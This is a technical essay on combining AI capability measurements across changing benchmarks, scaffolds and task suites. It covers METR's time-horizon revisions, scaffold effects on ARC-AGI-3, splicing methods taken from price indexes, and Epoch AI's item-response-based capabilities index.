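The difference in slope between Vivaria and Inspect depends partly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose higher horizon under Inspect contributes 0.43 of the 1.04 doublings even though its scores did not differ significantly between the two. It also depends on which models serve as endpoints. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, released eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, the doubling time is 113 days under Vivaria and 102 under Inspect. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, growth is faster under Vivaria, with a doubling time of 115 days compared with 124 under Inspect.

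A straight line fitted to all five changes in the table against release date rises by 0.48 doublings a year. With only five points, the 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.3 to 1.3, which includes zero but also effects large enough to ruin a long forecast. Adding older overlap models would be the most efficient way to narrow the interval, because they widen the spread of release dates.

METR then ran three of the models on the new suite in both systems. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes under Vivaria and 5 under Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119. The gap for o3 disappeared and the gap for GPT-4o shrank, although rounding to whole minutes makes the exact size of GPT-4o's gap uncertain. If Inspect put older models at a lasting disadvantage, it should have shown up again in this rerun. The rerun did not include Sonnet 4.5, so it tests only GPT-4o's part in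 the original discrepancy.

The result could also depend on which company developed each model. GPT-4o and o3 are from OpenAI, and the three models without a significant difference are from Anthropic. A prompt or tool format that suited OpenAI's models would produce this result even if release date had no effect. In a series that includes both companies' models, such a format would mostly add scatter.

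### Claude Code and Codex as scaffolds

METR usually tests models in scaffolds much simpler than the products programmers use, and some critics think this hides progress. The LessWrong post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the change in real-world ability came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart doesn't show it because METR doesn't test models in those products.

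METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a scaffold with little more than a basic loop of actions. It also compares GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, where copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them before the scaffold carries one out.

METR used bootstrapping, which resamples the data at random many times and recomputes the horizons each time. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, about what chance would produce. Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5% of samples, which favors Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

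To check whether Claude Code had run short of tokens, METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the preliminary horizon estimate. The study used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version made for the Codex scaffold. According to the study, GPT-5-Codex might do better but was unlikely to more than double the horizon. A doubling would equal several months of trend growth, so the study does not rule out a scaffold gain large enough to matter to a forecast.

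Some failures occurred because developers built Codex and Claude Code mainly for people who check the work as it proceeds, whereas METR's tasks have no human in the loop. At the end of many runs in Codex, for example, GPT-5 offered further help to a user who did not exist. Claude Code could therefore have made programmers much more productive without lengthening the horizon on METR's tasks.

The study isn't a fully crossed design because each model ran only in its own developer's product, and the two baselines differed. Earlier tests give some evidence about the slope, meaning whether Claude Code helps newer models more. METR had tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and later with Claude Opus 4, and saw no major improvement. If the benefit had grown with newer models, Opus 4.5 should have gained noticeably. These tests used different versions of Claude Code and of the task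 suite, so they can rule out only a large effect.

In preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Running every model in just one of these scaffolds would therefore have favoured one developer.

### ARC-AGI-3: a large scaffold effect

On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of scaffold matters far more. The ARC Prize Foundation launched this benchmark in March 2026. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the model has to work out by playing. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

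OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how the official scaffold lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages when the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises older material instead of dropping it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

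ARC Prize now reports results in two scaffolds. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The other, the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's best scores as 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the adapter. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold and 100% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

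A series that ignores the scaffold would rise 92 points in eight weeks, from GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% in July to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in September. In the standard scaffold, the gain was 55 points. The adapter added the other 37 for Astra, which is S + I in the formula. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the effect of the harness (another word for scaffold), since more than half of the rise appears without the adapter.

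Splitting the 37 points into S and I would require GPT-5.6 Sol's score with the adapter on the same games. OpenAI reported a 25-point gain for that model on the public games, but ARC Prize scored Astra on a semi-private set. If Sol's gain were the same on that set, the interaction would be about 12 points. That would probably understate how much more Astra benefits from the adapter, because Astra started at 62.7% and gained 37.2 of the 37.3 points available.

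The upper limit makes the comparison between the two newest OpenAI models even less informative. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the standard score rose by 7.6 points and the adapted score by 0.1. The adapted scores were too close to the limit to measure a difference between the models, so the formula's interaction of −7.5 points does not show that the adapter helped the newer model less.

The date when the series reaches its limit also depends on the scaffold. Claude Opus 5, released in July, has an official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model, run in the company's own scaffold, completed every level. So a model from before GPT-6 Astra could already do this kind of task almost perfectly with enough software around it.

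Published tables can hide a change of scaffold. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6, 30.16% for Opus 5, 99.95% for GPT-6 and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 in a single column, without giving the scaffold. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) gives Fable 5.2's score in the standard scaffold as 79%, so the figure in the column presumably comes from the adapter. The choice of scaffold also changes which model leads, since Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard scaffold but slightly behind it in the column.

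### Gains expressed as training compute

Scaffold gains measured in points on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to compare with gains measured in doublings of a time horizon because the units differ. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score with the new tool or scaffold, and a model without it would need an estimated C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

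Most of the estimates come from published comparisons, and none from new experiments. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On several benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which had taken an estimated 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. The table shows some of the estimates.

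| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Where it applied | Cost of running the model, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Above 20 | Facts, mathematics and questions about dates | 1 |
| WebGPT, a model trained to use a web browser | Above 13 | One question-answering benchmark | 1 |
| Chain of thought, a prompt to reason step by step | Above 9 | Many benchmarks | 10 |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches over possible actions | Above 10 | A programming benchmark | About 80 |

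Most of the surveyed techniques had gains equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute. Teaching a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These gains were measured on particular benchmarks, though, and a calculator does not improve a model as broadly as 20 times the training compute would.

If the computation used for leading models grows by a factor of r each year, a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of k matches log k / log r years of that growth. Assuming r is 4, a gain of 5 matches about 1.2 years and a gain of 20 about 2.2. This conversion doesn't count improvements in training methods.

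A constant k moves the whole curve forward by the same number of years, which is a level shift when the score rises steadily. If k increases with model size, the slope changes too. Davidson and colleagues mention that chain-of-thought prompting usually helped larger models more, but they do not estimate how the gains they measured varied with model size.

Since 2023, part of this gain has moved from the scaffold into the model. OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they answer, so the user doesn't have to ask for it. A crossed test of such a model would count that reasoning as a model effect, except where a scaffold interferes with it, as on ARC-AGI-3. A 2023 estimate of scaffold gains therefore can't simply be added to the trend for models trained since then.

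### One fixed scaffold or the best one for each model

Running every model in one scaffold measures how much better new models are when the software around them stays the same. This is the purpose of ARC Prize's standard scaffold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation responded to OpenAI's experiment by defending the shared setup as a way to keep comparisons fair. A developer deciding whether to replace the model in an existing product needs this kind of series.

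But the effect of a fixed scaffold on scores can change, because the scaffold can become a worse fit as developers change how they train models. Discarding private reasoning has no effect on a model that produces none, but it greatly hurts the performance of one trained to rely on it. Scores measured with the fixed scaffold would then rise more slowly than scores measured with a suitable one.

A series that uses the best available scaffold for each model instead helps predict what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. It is the one to extend when forecasting the automation of some kind of work, or when a dangerous ability will appear, since users will choose whatever software works best. OpenAI argues for testing models with the settings it uses in its own products, because they match real use most closely. METR's practice of choosing a scaffold for each model is close to this policy.

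However, the series then also depends on the evaluator's effort. Starace points out that Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of their models and did less for the others. Choosing the highest of several scores also creates an upward bias. If two scaffolds are equally good and each score has an independent random error with standard deviation s, the higher score will average 0.56s above the true value. METR avoids most of this bias by using separate development and test tasks.

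The date a scaffold became available also matters. If an evaluator reruns all models in today's best scaffolds, the older models benefit from software that nobody had when they were released. The resulting slope describes progress in models when all of them use current scaffolds. A history of what people could do with AI should instead pair each model with the scaffolds of its time. If a later scaffold makes an old model more capable, the new result should be a separate point at the scaffold's date. For example, Opus 5's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 belongs at the date when Strands Agents' scaffold could achieve it, which may be later than the model's release in July.

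A forecaster who has both series can extend the fixed-scaffold trend and add an explicit assumption about scaffold progress. Suppose better models add two doublings a year in a fixed scaffold and better scaffolds add another half a doubling a year. After two years, the forecast with scaffold progress is twice as high as the one without it. If a scaffold improvement is a one-off, the forecaster should count it only once.

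There is little evidence for the yearly figure. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared specialised scaffolds with a general one, found too few data over time to estimate how scaffolds have improved. The measured effects also differ too much between tests to apply a result from one to another. The effect was close to zero for Claude Code on METR's tasks, but scaffolding nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Until evaluators rerun the same models in successive scaffolds, forecasts should include both a case where scaffold gains continue and one where they stop.

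## Joining old and new versions of a series when the tasks change

When an evaluator replaces its task suite, older models have scores on the old tasks and newer models have scores on the new ones. Rerunning every old model on the new suite would make the scores comparable, but some old models are usually no longer available. The forecaster then has to splice the two versions, as statistical agencies routinely do with price indexes.

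### How statistical agencies splice a series

A consumer price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. People's purchases change, so every so often the agency replaces the basket. In one month, the overlap period, it prices both baskets. Suppose the old index stands at 120 in that month and the agency sets the new one to 100. It then multiplies all later values of the new index by 120/100. If the new basket costs 5% more a year later, the published index rises from 120 to 126. This is a ratio splice:

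spliced value = new value × (old value in the overlap period / new value in the overlap period)

A spliced series takes its level from the old basket and all later growth from the new one. Chain-linking repeats the splice each time the basket changes, so the index after n changes is the product of n growth factors, called links, each measured on the basket in use at the time.

A chained index can drift from a direct comparison of the first and last periods. Suppose an agency follows two goods and computes each link as the plain average of their price ratios. In the first year, one good doubles in price and the other stays the same, so the link is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. In the second year, the first good returns to its old price, so the link is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. An index that starts at 100 ends at 112.5, although both prices are back where they started. Geometric means would give links of 1.41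 and 0.71, whose product is 1. This is a good reason to average ratios geometrically, whether they are ratios of prices or of time horizons.

Geometric means don't remove an error that has the same sign in every link. Evaluators tend to write tasks that the best current models fail, and those models are also the obvious ones to run on both suites. Suppose this selection lowers their horizons on the new suite by 10% compared with equally able models that weren't used to choose the tasks. The splice then multiplies every later reading by 1/0.9, making it 11% too high. After five such revisions, the series is 69% too high. Independent random errors grow more slowly. If each link has an error of s doublings, n links together have an error of s√n.

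An agency usually has one overlap period, whereas an evaluator can have many overlap models, each giving its own estimate of the splice factor. A ratio splice assumes that the ratio of new to old values is the same for all of them, apart from noise. Let r be the base-2 logarithm of a model's new horizon divided by its old one. If r changes steadily with release date t, so that r = r₀ + r₁t, and the old trend was y = a + bt, the trend on the new suite is

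y = (a + r₀) + (b + r₁)t

The average of r shows how far the middle of the line has moved, but not how much the slope has changed (r₁). To estimate r₁, the forecaster needs overlap models from both ends of the period.

### METR's revision of January 2026

METR calls its original measurements Time Horizon 1.0 and the revised ones Time Horizon 1.1. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026), so the suite was becoming too easy.

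METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, leaving 102 of the original 170 unchanged in a suite of 228. The new tasks all came from HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks, and had passed its quality checks since the first paper. Most of the removed or updated tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

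METR's comparison gives both an old and a new horizon for seven models:

| Model | Released | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | New/old | r (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 1106 | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 1.07 | +0.10 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 | +0.36 |
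| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 | +0.15 |

The geometric mean of the seven ratios is 0.96, so splicing the series with that single factor would change almost nothing. But the values for both models from 2023 fell and those for all five from 2025 rose, which is hard to explain as noise. A straight line fitted to r against release date rises by 0.55 doublings a year, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.96.

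The splice factor therefore depends heavily on the choice of overlap models. The two GPT-4 versions give a factor of 0.52, and the five later models give 1.23. A forecaster who used only the 2025 models, which are the easiest to rerun, would raise the horizons of all the old models, even though the horizons of the 2023 models should have come down.

The doubling times, in days, show the same tilt:

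| Models included | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 | 197 (with 1.0 values for models before 2023) |
| 2023 onwards | 165 (95% interval 129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

Estimated growth since 2023 is 2.21 doublings a year on the old suite and 2.79 on the new one. The difference of 0.58 is close to the 0.55 estimated from the overlap models, even though METR fitted its two trends to slightly different sets of models. METR describes progress as 20% more rapid on the new suite, but that is roughly the fall in the doubling time. The growth rate is 26% higher.

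The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 kept their old values, which amounts to a splice with a factor of one. This is defensible because the horizons of such weak models depend mainly on very short tasks, and METR added none. GPT-4 lies near the middle of the series, so lowering its value shifts the trend line more than it changes the slope.

However, the join makes the series more bent. It holds the first three models in place and lowers the March 2023 version of GPT-4 by 0.63 doublings, so growth looks slower before that date and faster after it. METR found that the joined series fits a straight line slightly less well than the old one did. Part of any break found around 2023 therefore probably comes from the join.

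### Why the slope changed

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different underlying trend. It had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks, and it considers the new suite enough of an improvement to justify a small change in what the series measures.

METR also changed its evaluation software, but this does not appear to have caused the differences in horizon estimates. When METR ran three models on both suites in the old software, GPT-4o's horizon was about a third lower on the new suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was the same, and o3's was about a quarter higher.

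This pattern would appear if the new short tasks were harder for AI systems than old ones of the same human length, or if the new long tasks were easier. The human times also changed for 26 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with human time between 2 and 30 minutes, which may have added to the effect. In that range, which includes GPT-4's horizon, a small change in the tasks can shift a horizon a long way.

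The new doubling time since 2023 is inside the old confidence interval, but this doesn't show that changing the tasks had little effect. METR points out that the interval describes how the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so their results should differ by less than the interval allows.

Some readers took the revision as evidence that AI progress had sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post arguing that horizons now grow tenfold a year, calls the faster estimates the most relevant part of the update and contrasts them with the old doubling time of seven months. That comparison combines a later starting date with a new task suite. On the old suite, counting only models since 2024, rather than all models since 2019, raises the growth rate from 1.87 to 3.35 doublings a year. The revision then raises it to 4.12. The later starting date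 therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. The rest comes from the revision, which gives a better estimate of past progress if the new tasks are better, but models did not start improving faster in January.

### A splice that also stretches the scale

For METR's two suites, a better conversion would allow the splice factor to depend on the horizon. Test theorists call a conversion with both a shift and a stretch linear equating. Fitting one to the logarithms of the seven pairs gives

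new horizon = 58 minutes × (old horizon / 58 minutes)^1.26

The old and new suites give the same horizon at about an hour. The new suite gives shorter horizons than the old one below that point and longer horizons above it. Each doubling on the old suite corresponds to 1.26 doublings on the new one, which matches the 26% rise in the growth rate. METR did not re-estimate the horizon of xAI's Grok 4, which was 109 minutes on the old suite. Multiplying by the constant factor of 0.96 would convert this to 105 minutes, while applying the 1.26 ratio of doublings would convert it to 128 minutes.

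The conversion formula is rough, typically off by a factor of about 1.3. The seven models fall into two groups, with none between 8.5 and 56 minutes. The formula gives 439 minutes for Opus 4.5, well above the measured 320, so it shouldn't be extended to stronger models.

A stretch also compounds when a series has several links. If three successive revisions each turned one doubling into 1.26 doublings, the measured growth rate would double without any change in the models. A forecaster with a chained series should therefore run some old models on every version and compare their measured growth across the whole chain.

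### Saturation above 16 hours

Time Horizon 1.1 began to reach its limit within weeks. Its longest tasks take people less than 30 hours, and few of its tasks take more than eight. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

A 50% horizon is easiest to estimate when the suite has many tasks shorter than it and many longer. For a model that succeeds at nearly every task, the fitted curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest tasks, so the estimate depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate, which Cotra did not take literally, is an example.

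Opus 4.6's horizon also depended heavily on a few tasks. About 15% of the suite is public. When METR left those tasks out, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems. On one of these, which involves training a small chat model, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Leaked answers could explain such a result, but Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. Opus 4.6 is also strong at similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so METR attributes the drop to noise from having so few tasks.

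Saturation also makes the next splice more difficult. A new suite of longer, harder tasks can measure the newest models well, but their horizons on the old suite are unreliable, which makes the ratios of new to old horizons unreliable too. The weakest models may fail every task on the new suite. The most useful models for joining the new suite to Time Horizon 1.1 are those with horizons of perhaps one to eight hours, which both suites can measure.

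### The revision of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's second major update on 20 November 2026. The new suite, TH2, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended work related to AI research.

Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for TH2, or about 110 days. That looks like an acceleration compared with the 131 days on Time Horizon 1.1 for models since 2023, but a slowdown compared with the 89 days for models since 2024. Forecasters should match the starting dates and run some of the same models on both suites before making either comparison.

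Joining the two suites at their newest points doesn't work either. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of 12 hours on the old suite. About seven months later, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, on the new one. That is 1.7 doublings higher, which suggests one doubling every four months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean a doubling every two and a half months, and the upper end would mean that horizons had shrunk.

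Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, which adds further uncertainty. In an earlier analysis, METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt. If every estimate were off by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, but if people overestimate long projects more than short ones, growth will look faster than it is.

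Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. None of the designs was useful to the staff, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On evaluation design, however, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

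These ratings can't be added directly to the time-horizon series, because they record a position relative to a bar rather than a task length in human hours. Two ratings a year apart are also too few to estimate a growth rate. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

Progress on the two kinds of task may also differ because of how developers train models. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Success is easiest to reward when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and harder when it is ill-defined or takes months to show, as in choosing a research direction. A suite with more judgment tasks could therefore have a different slope from a suite of coding tasks, in which case no constant factor would convert one series into the other.

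Data from AI companies suggest that models do worse on everyday work than on test tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. Faisal also describes an analysis by the author and investor Ramez Naam of internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the real-world horizon at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly 5 hours for Google and 11 hours for OpenAI, or 33 and 41 times as long.

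Dividing METR's horizons by 40 to get a forecast for real work would be another ratio splice. It would need evidence that the gap stays the same from one generation of models to the next, which two companies' figures from about the same date can't provide.

### Revisions without new tasks

METR's figures can also change when the tasks, models and runs stay the same, as they did when METR corrected its curve-fitting mistake in March 2026. Instead of simply finding the best-fitting horizon h and steepness β for each model, the software had maximised

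10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

The subtracted term is a regularization penalty, which discourages extreme values. Here it favoured a small β, so every fitted curve was a little too flat.

A flatter curve raises a strong model's estimated 50% horizon and lowers a weak model's. Suppose a strong model is known to succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks. Under the logistic curve, its 50% horizon is 2 hours × 4^(1/β), which is 8 hours if β is 1 and 11.3 hours if β is 0.8. If a weak model succeeds at 20% of one-minute tasks, its 50% horizon is 1 minute / 4^(1/β), which falls from 15 seconds to under 11 for the same change in β. The mistake therefore made growth look faster than it was.

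Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and affected earlier models less. If only the newest models' horizons had fallen, and by the full 20%, the doubling time since 2023 would have lengthened by about five days, much less than the 34-day difference from changing the tasks.

The choice of curve matters more as the suite saturates. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even those, and a few such failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Both changes occurred because the fitted curve became steeper, with β rising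 from about 0.6 to about 0.95.

METR tried a range of alternatives. One capped the predicted chance of success at 99.5%, so that a failure on an easy task would have less effect on the fit. Others replaced the logistic curve with one that approaches certainty more slowly, or assumed no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about 2. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and generally changed those of other models less. The corrected series may therefore still have some of the tilt that the regularization mistake produced.

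To compare the methods, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same β for every model predicted these results best. A model's 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β), where h is its 50% horizon. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is therefore the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, and the two trends have the same doubling time.

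Errors in the human times are the part of the analysis METR is least sure about. Its simplest check capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. A second check, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds noise to the human times, refits the horizons and measures how much they rise. It then extrapolates backwards from that relationship to estimate what the horizons would be without even the original noise. The correction of roughly a third for Opus 4.6 comes from this method, and METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

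The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler treated the human times as uncertain throughout, which widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47% but, like the other variations, changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The difference between a 28% and a 47% rise is only 0.2 doublings, so even if the smallest rise had been at the start of the series and the largest at the end, the slope would have changed little.

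ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the doubling time. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish the long tasks faster than the people who did the short ones would have. The newest models' estimated horizons would then be too low. If the people on the longest tasks were twice as fast, the trend would end one doubling too low. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

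## Putting scores from different benchmarks on one scale

A splice joins two suites through the models tested on both. When there are dozens of benchmarks, most of which saturate within a few years, a forecaster can instead estimate all the models' abilities and all the benchmarks' difficulties together. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, works this way.

### The equation behind the ECI

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues fit one equation to every score:

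score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α the benchmark's slope, and σ the same logistic function as in METR's curve. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to answering most of them correctly within a narrow range of ability, so the curve is steep.

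Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML with a slope of 0.08. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The same gain in score can therefore represent nearly three times as much progress on WeirdML as on ARC-AGI.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Without using release dates, they then used software to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

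The scores alone don't determine the scale, because adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves α(C − D) unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Using other benchmarks instead made little difference to their estimates.

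The current ECI sets the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of one, then converts the results to its usual scale. Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 define this scale, their scores have no margin of error. The choice of anchors changes the points gained per year but not the ratio between growth rates in two periods, which is what matters for finding a break.

### Two benchmarks and three models

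Scores from Epoch AI's data illustrate how a shared model links two benchmarks. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME contains competition mathematics problems.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | no score | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 2.31 |
| GPT-5 | no score | 87% | 6.80 |

Taking log-odds of both sides of the equation gives log(p/(1 − p)) = α(C − D), where p is the score. We anchor the scale to GSM8K by setting its D = 0 and α = 1, and assume for now that the harder test's slope is also 1. The abilities of Llama 2-70B and GPT-4o mini are then the log-odds of their GSM8K scores, 0.85 and 2.31. GPT-4o mini scores 7% on the harder test, a log-odds of −2.59, so that test's difficulty is 2.31 + 2.59 = 4.90. GPT-5 scores 87% on the same test, a log-odds of 1.90, so its ability is 4.90 + 1.90 = 6.80.

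Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 are 5.95 units apart on the common scale, although they share no benchmark. The comparison depends entirely on GPT-4o mini. If GPT-4o mini had scored 10% instead of 7% on the harder test, GPT-5's estimated ability would be 0.39 units lower, even though GPT-5's own score would be the same.

Determining the second slope also requires a second shared model. Llama 3.1-8B scored 82% on GSM8K and 3% on the harder test. From Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o mini, the log-odds rise by 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.89 on the harder test, which gives a slope of 1.1. But if the second shared model is the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 92% and 1%, the slope is about −16, which would mean that models with higher GSM8K scores do worse on the harder test. Scores this close to 0% or 100% are poor for linking benchmarks because a one-point difference changes the log-odds a lot. The full fit compares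 scores instead of log-odds, so such results have little effect on it, and Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

### Common questions and common test-takers

The equation comes from item response theory, a branch of test theory that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Epoch AI explains that it was first used in education to compare students who had sat different exams. Putting two exams on one scale, known as test equating, requires either common test-takers, who sit both exams, or common items, which are questions that appear in both. GPT-4o mini was a common test-taker in the example. In METR's January 2026 revision, the seven overlap models were common test-takers and the 102 unchanged tasks were common items.

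The ECI treats a whole benchmark as a single item because results on individual questions are often unavailable. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark in half would double its influence on the index, even though the answers would be the same.

Fitting all the benchmarks together uses every link at once, whereas a chain of splices depends on each join. A joint fit still fails where links are scarce. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's software and added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, but these have so few links to the public data that the resulting scores aren't comparable with the public ECI.

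Adding new data to a joint fit also changes old values. Epoch AI listed o3 at 144.3 on its high setting in an earlier data release, and at 147.1 in a later table. GPT-5 is fixed at 150, so the estimated step from o3 to GPT-5 fell from 5.7 points to 2.9. New benchmarks, the switch to a new fitting method and the merging of settings could all have contributed. A forecaster should therefore take all the values from one release and note its date.

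Epoch AI points out that ECI difficulty means difficulty for AI systems, not for people. Ho and colleagues nevertheless found that their ability estimates predicted METR's horizons fairly well. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the shared models, and it explained 85% of the variation among the rest. METR's results were not an input to the index at that time, but they are now one of its 59 inputs, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, so agreement between the two series is weaker evidence than it used to be.

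A single ability score also hides differences between models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding test SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, uses four abilities instead of one and adds groups of people as test-takers. Four of its ten runs converged on a second solution, which moved the forecast dates for overtaking human experts by a few months to years. The data apparently can't reliably support the extra detail.

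### How a scaffold's gain gets into the index

Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, with a consistent setup. Other scores come from benchmark makers and AI developers, who often use different scaffolds for different models. The equation has no term for the scaffold, so a gain from a better scaffold is counted as something else.

Suppose a new tool adds g units of ability on the harder test in the example. If only GPT-5 uses it, the fit overestimates GPT-5's ability by g. If GPT-4o mini also uses the tool on that test, both scores rise, so the fit lowers the test's estimated difficulty by g and leaves GPT-5's ability at 6.80. The index can therefore jump when only the test setup changed, and it can miss a real gain from a tool that everyone adopted.

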